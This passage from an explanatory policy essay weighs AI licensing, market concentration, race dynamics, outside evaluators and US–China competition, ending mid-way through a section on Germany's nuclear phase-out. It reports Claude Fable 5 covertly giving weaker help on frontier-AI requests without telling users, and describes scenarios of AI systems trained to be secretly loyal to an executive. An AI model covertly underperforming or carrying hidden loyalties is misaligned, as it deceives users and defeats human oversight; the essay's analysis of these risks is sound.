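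The dispute supports Ball's distrust of licensing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the three judges suggested at the hearing that AI's unpredictability, combined with the government's distrust of Anthropic, was enough reason to see a risk. The third called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach". Every frontier model is unpredictable, so an official who is allowed to act for that reason can choose which company to punish. A licensing agency would have this choice whenever a company wanted to release a model. It could withhold approval until the company dropped its limits on surveillance, and call the delay a safety measure.

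But the government needed no AI safety law to do any of this. It used laws about government suppliers and threatened to use a 1950 law on industrial production. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* therefore proposes repealing the supply chain law itself, arguing that the government has shown it cannot use that law responsibly.

Spreading AI more widely, as Howard and Hotz recommend, would not have protected Americans from surveillance in this case. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. With an equally capable open model, the department would not have needed a supplier. Even with Claude, the restrictions were only contract terms, since Anthropic could not see how the military used the model or enforce the limits technically.

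A law limiting the government's own use of AI would have dealt with the problem more directly. Anthropic had kept its surveillance restriction partly because it believed existing law did not address what AI makes possible. Ball applauds AI companies for caring about these limits, and thinks legal restrictions on the government's use of AI will be of "paramount importance". He also warns against equating government control with democratic control. Someone who shares his fear of tyranny could support such a law and still oppose licensing.

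Supporters of licensing could reduce the danger by making the agency independent of the president, giving it a narrow legal test and letting companies appeal quickly. Appeals may be the least reliable of these protections. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It called the harm to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk" and declined to manage military AI purchases during a war. The government could make a similar national security argument about any frontier model.

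## Is some concentration of power an acceptable price?

Some supporters of safety rules agree with Howard and Ball that rules may leave fewer companies able to build frontier models, but argue that officials can watch three companies more closely than thirty, and that a company with few rivals has less reason to cut corners. The economists Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue similarly in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that competition may push developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research, so a concentrated market might handle accidents and misuse better.

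People inside the companies describe the same pressure. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

### Why more competitors could mean less caution

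*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this argument into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

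A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, so each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e, the difference between winning and watching a rival win. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The team stops cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss:

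se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses total safety. The table uses μ = 1 and e = 1, so dropping all precautions helps a team as much as rising from the lowest capability to the highest.

| Teams | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

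In the model, knowing about rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Transparency laws could have this effect, since they inform competitors as well as the public. However, the model leaves out the possibility that teams could use the information to negotiate, or that a government could use it to stop them.

The number of teams matters less than it appears to from the table, because halving the enmity has the same effect in the formula as halving the number of teams. With five teams, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 80% to 60%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

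More competitors can make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability counts for ten times as much as skipping precautions (μ = 10), the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams skip precautions under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

These percentages are not forecasts, since the model has a single winner and no regulator. Later models changed some of its assumptions. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2020) made teams pay to compete and found that only the most competitive would take part, so the number of teams would probably never be very large. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) found that the case for regulation depends on how long the race lasts. If somebody can win soon, teams that ignore safety tend to win at society's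 expense, which is a reason to regulate. In a longer race, society sometimes does better if developers take more risks.

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, because companies compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practices drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It works best for the company in the lead, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

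### Concentration without regulation

Much of the concentration has happened without rules, although the supporters' concession assumes that rules would cause it. Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. Training is a large fixed cost, while answering one more query costs very little. If a model costs $2 billion to train, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $20 from each, and one with 10 million has to recover $200. Chips, data and experienced researchers are also scarce. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among less capable models, which are cheaper to train.

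*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, by Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as today's counterparts of the old telecom and computing giants. The same three companies were named three years earlier, in 2023, as the main producers of frontier models. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions and says the universities behind many of the original breakthroughs are essentially unable to access the systems built on them.

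The three companies have not become one, however. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

A transparency law adds almost nothing to this concentration because it costs little to comply with. Licensing could add more if it kept out a fourth company or made the positions of the present three permanent. But in the first column of the race model, going from four teams to three lowers the risk only from 75% to 67%, while going from two to one lowers it from 50% to zero, because a single team has nobody to race. The largest gain in safety therefore comes from creating a monopoly, and accepting only "some" concentration brings much less.

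A law could instead raise safety directly. If every team in the model had to keep s at 0.9, none could gain a lead by skimping on safety, and the risk would be 10% with either two teams or five. Such a law might be easier to enforce with fewer companies, but the companies would be safer because of the law.

Vipra and Korinek treat concentration as a reason to regulate. They would keep the market open to challengers and regulate the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, holding them to standards for safety and equal access for customers. They also warn that concentration may increase regulatory capture, so a government that accepts a few dominant developers may find it harder to regulate them later.

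### Seizing power with AI

A monopoly in AI could do much more harm than raising prices. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, examines how a few people, or even one, could use AI to take over a state. It concerns systems far more capable than those of 2025, which would surpass the best human experts at tasks such as hacking, designing weapons and planning strategy.

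A head of state could replace many soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. In one scenario, military officials under pressure from a foreign rival buy robots trained to follow both the law and the president, without deciding which takes priority. The president then orders something illegal, and some of the robots comply.

A company's chief executive could also replace employees with obedient AI systems and tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, until some of the systems were running military equipment. Even without secret loyalties, a few people with exclusive access to the best models could use them to develop weapons or hack military robots.

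*AI-Enabled Coups* argues that the risk of a coup is significantly higher if only one project is building frontier AI, but still serious if there are several. It recommends that developers share their capabilities with several independent groups, and that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and avoid centralising development unless other risks make it necessary. Someone as worried about extinction as Tegmark could invoke that exception, arguing that a single project is necessary to stop the race.

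A single supplier is also a single point of failure. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of delivering military robots with a hidden flaw or loyalty. With one supplier, the whole robot force has a 10% chance of being compromised. With three independent suppliers, the chance that all the robots are compromised falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least some are rises to about 27%. Using three suppliers is therefore only an improvement if the uncompromised robots can stop the compromised ones. *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to carry out a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening.

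Giving everyone the most capable models would create a different danger. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups* considers what happens when hacking skills like those of Mythos, Anthropic's most capable line of models, spread to competitors' models and eventually to open ones. Smaller groups could then attack important digital systems at a politically sensitive moment. Sharing access among several institutions that can check one another is therefore safer than a monopoly or unrestricted release.

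### Anthropic's restriction on competing research

In June 2026 Anthropic restricted the use of one of its models without any government telling it to. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a version of its new Mythos model with extra safeguards. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the restriction in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests. Fable would deliberately give weaker help with some requests about building frontier models, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

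Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company did not want to speed up developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. The restriction covered work such as designing AI chips and building the infrastructure to train large models. Helping competitors less is also good for business, so the safety and commercial reasons are hard to tell apart.

Ball called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Howard objected that Anthropic still let its staff use the model for frontier research, which would widen its lead. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led the company's work on an AI scientist, feared the policy would harm research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. That fear seems exaggerated because the restriction targeted a narrow kind of engineering, although filters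 do sometimes block requests they aren't meant to block.

Anthropic apologised and changed the policy within about two days. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reported that Fable would now visibly pass any flagged request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic had chosen hidden safeguards because visible ones take longer to make robust, since users can probe them for weaknesses. Willison would have preferred the company to drop the restriction altogether. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* argues instead that a company may legitimately refuse to help its competitors, but that hiding the refusal was a serious mistake.

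Konwinski complains that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make. Public criticism ended the secrecy but not the restriction, and critics knew what to criticise only because Anthropic had disclosed it.

Such restrictions will matter more if AI does more of the research. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and its models double its rate of progress, while its competitors continue at the old rate. After a year the leader has made two years' worth of progress and its competitors one, so its lead has grown to 15 months.

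### Sharing the models and the computing

Howard proposed a way to prevent this, in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. Howard says the frontier then can't advance "by definition", but a competitor could use the model to build a better one and take first place. The restriction would then pass to that competitor. The leader could also keep working with its older models. The plan would limit any one company's lead more reliably than it would slow AI down. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down, and offered the plan to people who say they do.

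In the race model, this kind of sharing lowers the enmity because a losing team still gets to use the winner's AI. But this works only if the sharing is real. *Could Internal Model Transparency Tame the AI Race*, which discusses a similar plan for companies to offer their internal models to competitors, warns that companies might supply weakened versions or charge absurd prices. To catch weakened versions, somebody would have to compare the model sold to outsiders with the one the staff use.

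Public computing would help people who don't work for a leading company. SB 1047 would have set up a public cluster, CalCompute. At the rental price used earlier, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. That is enough for a lot of safety research, but not for a new frontier model, which costs billions.

Konwinski wants a larger research commons with frontier-scale computing, access to the best models, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies. His model is the internet, which grew from open protocols although large telecom companies had good reason to close it. He admits that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that having less money would push researchers towards designs and alignment methods those companies overlook. The commons would give society more independent experts, but no way to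 stop a company from misusing a more powerful model.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to make a world with many AI developers less dangerous. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), he recommends speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software. He also ran nine Twitter polls about advanced AI. In every one, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly held by a company, a government or an international body, though Twitter users who answer Buterin's polls are not a representative sample of the public.

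Better air filters would not stop an uncontrollable superintelligence. In *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025), Buterin added an emergency measure, suggesting that industrial AI chips should need weekly signatures from several international bodies to keep running. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so the bodies could only halt all large-scale AI at once, and could not shut down one company to favour another. This would enforce a pause without creating the approved monopoly that Ball fears, provided no government could secretly make chips without the lock.

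### Inspectors who can publish

Outside evaluators do not disperse power, but they make it harder to abuse in secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work with access similar to an employee's. The company says evaluators should not own shares in the business they inspect. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR sent six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

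It soon used that right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. The race model offers some support for this secrecy, but the public has to take METR's word for much of the analysis. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

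Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations. The evaluator Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its part as six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with agreed limits on what they can access and the right to explain those limits publicly. They will check whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. An auditor checking whether a model is secretly loyal to a chief executive would need similar access.

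NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but agreed that they had not received employee-level access. This is mixed evidence for Amodei's "Race to the Top", since a competitor copied Anthropic's practice within about two months but weakened it. Under the legal requirement that Amodei proposes, companies would no longer decide how much their evaluators may see.

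## Would regulation hand the lead to China?

An American law can make OpenAI and Anthropic admit inspectors, but not DeepSeek. Many critics consider this reason enough to oppose regulation. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the technology's greatest risk. On a podcast a month later, he said he expected the Chinese Communist Party to give other authoritarian rulers the means to run "a perpetual A.I.-enforced authoritarian state" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says A.I. could eliminate the need for labor*).

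The argument has four premises:

1. Safety rules slow American developers appreciably.
2. Chinese developers do not slow down as well.
3. The delay is long enough for China to take the lead.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risk that the rules reduce.

The argument fails against a particular rule if any of its four premises is false for that rule, and rules differ enormously in how much they slow anyone down. Some critics of regulation hardly rely on the argument. Ball told Shapira that China becoming the dominant technological power would be bad but wasn't his nightmare. He did think it a "really big cost" for a country to slow itself down deliberately while others carry on.

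### How much would the rules slow American developers?

A transparency law slows AI companies very little, because they can release models without waiting for approval. If a company with 5,000 employees assigned 50 of them full-time to write its safety plans and incident reports, it would use 1% of its staff, and most of the 50 would be lawyers and safety testers rather than the people who design the next model.

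The effect of licensing depends on whether a company needs approval to sell a model or to train one. If it needs approval only to sell, a company facing a nine-month review loses nine months of sales, but its researchers can meanwhile use the model to build the next one. If it needs approval to train, the research has to wait too, and a pause would stop that research deliberately.

Even a delay in training can set back AI capabilities by much less than the length of the delay. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym, says Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three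 days. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo leads and for which Lifland was writing, thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Three days is about 7% of six weeks. The rest of the delay disappears, presumably because Anthropic's staff continue their research while the training run waits, so the run starts late but with better methods.

A legal waiting period would slow AI development more. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve future models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimated how long such rules would delay two milestones in the automation of work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from Lifland's group to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

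| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays add up because each new generation of models has to wait. They stay fairly short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. Both estimates come from one forecasting model, so their agreement adds little support for either.

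If these numbers are roughly right, even a fairly serious rule would delay American developers by only a few months. But Amodei hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two", and Gould and Bostock think his current proposals would not provide that much. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years. A rule that delays developers too little to give China the lead may therefore also do too little about the danger.

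### China's own rules

China already regulates its AI companies, though people who argue that regulation would hand it the lead often assume otherwise. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion have had to file details of them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023 and measures on generative AI that August. These measures are close to licensing, since a company has to pass a security assessment and register before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. The regulator had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

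A technical standard explains how to test a model. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The first group of risks is political and includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Other risks include discrimination, stolen trade secrets and violations of privacy. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, visibly and in the file's hidden data.

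None of these rules requires a developer to show that it can keep a model under control. The generative AI measures don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally, so a Chinese laboratory could train an extremely dangerous model for its own use without breaking them. The AI Safety Governance Framework does address loss of control, but it is voluntary. Its first version, published in September 2024, warns that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans.

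China would therefore need new rules to slow a race to superintelligence. Tegmark expects it to adopt them because he thinks the Communist Party would never let a company build something that might overthrow it. He told Ball that Elon Musk had met senior Chinese officials in spring 2023 and warned them that a Chinese superintelligence would end up running the country instead of the party. Tegmark said China introduced its first AI regulations within a month, but the dates don't fit. The algorithm rules were already a year old, and the regulator had published its draft measures on generative AI in April, before Musk visited Beijing at the end of May.

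Tegmark's reasoning can hold without the story. A government that can keep a chatbot off the market because of its political answers could also stop a training run, and would want to if it thought the run threatened its power. But nobody outside China's leadership knows how seriously it takes that threat, and the leadership also wants to catch up with the United States.

The Chinese rules are also some evidence about the first premise. Chinese companies have had to register their chatbots for more than three years, and the best of them are still within about a year of the American leaders. This is weak evidence about stricter licensing, because registration mainly concerns content and doesn't restrict research. But it suggests that an industry can advance quickly while a regulator decides what reaches the public.

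### How far ahead is the United States?

The American lead is largest in computing. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images and public documents that the site has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and projects 141,000 by early 2028, which would be about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

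The gap between the two countries' chip companies is also wide. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is slower. American export controls restrict the equipment and memory that Huawei needs to catch up. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028 as Chinese production grows, but it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period.

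China has plenty of electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of the country's power supply that could help it narrow the gap. Cheap power makes inefficient chips more practical to use, but it cannot replace chips that Huawei is unable to make. The comparison between Huawei and Nvidia also leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own or rent in other countries.

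Washington's decisions about chip sales could change the balance between the US and China much faster than a safety law could. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100, so three million would equal about 37 data centres the size of Horinger.

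Sales on that scale have not happened. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while building up their own supply. The same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

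The American lead in models is much smaller than the lead in computing. Amodei says it is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and the tests of open-weight models, most of them Chinese, generally found lags in the same range or shorter. By a rough calculation, a developer with 25 times less compute should need almost three years to match a given model if training becomes three times as efficient each year. Chinese companies catch up sooner partly because a few of them can concentrate the available chips on their best models. They also learn from published research and, as the House Homeland Security Committee complained, extract capabilities from American models.

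This copying weakens the third premise. If Chinese developers advance partly by distilling American models, slower American progress gives them less to copy. They would still catch up, but to get ahead they would have to do more of the research themselves, with far fewer chips. Chips will also matter more as AI does more of the research, because each additional AI system doing research needs computing power to run.

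The length of the American lead still limits what the United States can do alone. Three days is less than 2% of a six-month lead. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 126 days is about a third of a 12-month lead and more than two-thirds of a six-month one. The China argument is hard to answer for a two-year pause, which would probably use up the whole lead. Lifland concedes that the lead is "nowhere near" long enough for the slowdown he wants and writes that international coordination is probably necessary.

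Some safety rules would protect America's lead. A competitor that steals a model's weights catches up immediately without training its own model, so a law requiring better security would help American companies stay ahead. Rules that make cloud companies identify their customers could also help. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs a rule like this to enforce its existing chip restrictions, because it can't otherwise tell how China is using computing power.

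### A race for tools or a race to lose control

The fourth premise requires comparing two bad outcomes. Suppose a rule lowers the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 8% but raises the chance of Chinese dominance from 10% to 15%. The rule is worth having if losing control would be more than two and a half times as bad as Chinese dominance, and most people who think losing control means extinction would say it is. Someone with Ball's p(doom) of 0.01% would disagree, because the rule could then remove at most 0.01 percentage points of risk, and losing control would have to be more than 500 times as bad as Chinese dominance to justify it.

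Tegmark sees two races between countries rather than one. The first is for economic, technological and military dominance, and a country wins it by building the best tools that people can control. The second is to be the first to release a superintelligence that they don't know how to control. He calls the second a "suicide race" because the country that finishes first loses control along with everyone else.

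If Tegmark is right, the fourth premise is reasonable for the race to build controllable tools and false for the race to build superintelligence. Whether Washington or Beijing has the better controllable weapons matters a great deal, but if neither can stop a machine, it hardly matters whose laboratory built it. Tegmark would therefore race at full speed to build tools that can be controlled and forbid systems that can't. He thinks American security officials will come to see an uncontrolled superintelligence as a threat like any other, and that both governments can reach this conclusion out of self-interest.

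In practice the two races are hard to separate because they use the same models. An AI agent that can write software for a bank can also write software for training AI. Amodei describes a spectrum of ways to use AI in developing AI. At one end, companies have for years used models to make chips do their calculations more efficiently and to write code that filters training data. At the other, a future model could build its successor with no human involved, and that successor could build the next. A country that wants the best tools has a strong reason to keep automating more of its AI research, since that is the fastest way to get them.

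Developers may also be wrong about which race they are in. Ball doubted that any of the leading companies would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, would not have sold it either if they had understood what it did. This is a good answer to Ball, but it creates a problem for Tegmark's distinction between the two races. If a company can sincerely mistake an uncontrollable system for a tool, a government can't rely on the company to say when it has stopped building tools and started building something it can't control.

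A waiting period avoids part of the problem by restricting a use instead of a type of model. A bank could have the new agent immediately, while the company that made it would have to wait before using it for AI research. But the United States and China would each need assurance that the other's researchers were waiting. That would be hard to check, because from outside, a data centre running a bank's software looks much like one being used to design the next model.

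### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they expected to meet again in Miami in December. Their agreements on AI have been modest. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for a line to report AI incidents.

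The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that it was due to meet by November. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that economic officials had discussed sharing information about risks and warning each other early. By November the plan was to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

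In Shenzhen the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement. Neither the agreement nor the incident line limits how capable a model either side may build. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), the leaders were further apart on general rules. Xi's position fits Tegmark's prediction, but it would also suit a country that is behind and wants time to build better chips.

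A real slowdown would require the United States and China to check on each other. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately control the pace of AI progress. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. One signatory warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

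Anthropic has suggested arms control as a loose model for an AI slowdown. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles and wanted a credible way for laboratories to prove they had slowed down, but gave few details. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, doubted that the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

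Under the 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched crews destroy the missiles. Inspectors could count data centres in a similar way. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate Horinger's data centre capacity without entering the site. Checking compliance with a waiting period would be much harder, because an inspector would have to know which model the researchers inside were using. Evaluators with employee-like access might find out, but neither the United States nor China has agreed to admit the other's evaluators to its laboratories.

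No such treaty exists yet, and supporters of a slowdown disagree about what the United States should do first. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he would keep the export controls while seeking cooperation with China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good. Lifland goes further. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. This plan risks some of the American lead for a chance at an agreement, and it depends on whether Washington can tell, before the lead is gone, if China is refusing a deal or negotiating slowly.

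## What regulation did to medicines, nuclear power and online data

No country has yet licensed or paused frontier AI, so both sides argue from older technologies. Tegmark cites medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors, which all need a regulator's approval. In the debate Shapira hosted, Ball instead compared AI with computers, software and the internet, which developed under much lighter rules. Economists have studied several of these industries closely.

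### Medicines

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, joined Tegmark in calling for approval before release (Shibu, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026). According to IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), he said that convincing the FDA to approve a new drug takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and that AI should face at least that kind of requirement.

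Tegmark's main example is thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for nausea. He told Ball that it caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The usual estimate is about 10,000 affected births worldwide, most of them outside the United States. The FDA counted 17 American cases, though later researchers suspect there were more.

The American number is so low because the FDA never approved the drug for sale in those years. The manufacturer applied in September 1960, and the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety data until doctors abroad discovered the birth defects in late 1961. Some of the American cases came from samples that the company had given to more than a thousand doctors, supposedly for research, which was legal at the time.

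So the real history supports Tegmark's argument better than his version, in which the drug reached the American public anyway. But Kelsey was worried about nerve damage, and she had no evidence of birth defects when she first held up the application. Her delay protected Americans because other countries sold the drug and discovered the harm it did. A delay in one country would protect people much less from an AI system that could do damage worldwide no matter where somebody released it.

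The scandal led Congress to pass a stricter law in 1962. Until then, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA failed to object in time. The new law required the agency's approval and evidence that the drug worked. The requirement for evidence would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative, and economists have blamed that requirement for much of the delay in new drugs since.

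Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell from about 40 before the law to about 16 after it. He concluded that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. But Henry Grabowski and colleagues found in 1978 that pharmaceutical research had also become less productive in Britain, though the fall was smaller. The American law therefore probably explains only part of the American decline.

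Estimates of lives lost to delay can also be wrong. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell argued that practolol, a heart drug already on sale in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol then turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use.

The best evidence that the FDA was too slow comes from what happened after 1992, when Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers with the money. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years of life. Even on the least favourable of these numbers, faster review saved two and a half times as many years of life as were lost.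 This is a good argument for giving any AI agency enough staff, but it offers little support for abolishing review, because the FDA still had to approve every drug.

Ball objects more to the system's design than to its speed. He says the FDA developed under an industrial-era assumption that a disease takes the same form in everyone, so it asks for average results from large trials. Researchers have since learned that one person's cancer can differ greatly from another's and may need a different treatment. Changing the system is hard because many people now depend on it, including those who run the trials. Ball wants deep reform of the FDA but did not say it should close.

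*Law Proofing the Future* describes a general version of this problem, which lawyers call ossification. Changing a rule involves so many procedures and lawsuits that agency officials avoid it, and the rule stays in force after the facts have changed. But the FDA has adapted more than Ball's account suggests. In 2017 it approved a cancer drug for tumours with a certain genetic defect anywhere in the body. In 2025 it took about a week to let doctors in Philadelphia give a baby a gene-editing treatment designed for his mutations alone. Still, these changes came decades after the 1962 law, and AI changes much faster than medicine.

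### Nuclear power

Germany decided to close all its reactors after the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, studied the ten of seventeen reactors that had closed by 2017. They trained an algorithm on hourly data from German power plants, and used it to predict how much electricity each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Winters, in *The Unintended Consequences*, gives the estimates for 2017, with electricity in terawatt-hours (TWh):

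| | With the phase-out | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86.2 TWh | 139.4 TWh |
| Hard coal | 118.3 TWh | 89.8 TWh |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 160.4 TWh | 154.3 TWh |
| Gas | 39.8 TWh | 31.6 TWh |
| Net exports | 17.2 TWh | 27.4 TWh |
| Deaths from power-plant pollution | 8,550 | 7,407 |

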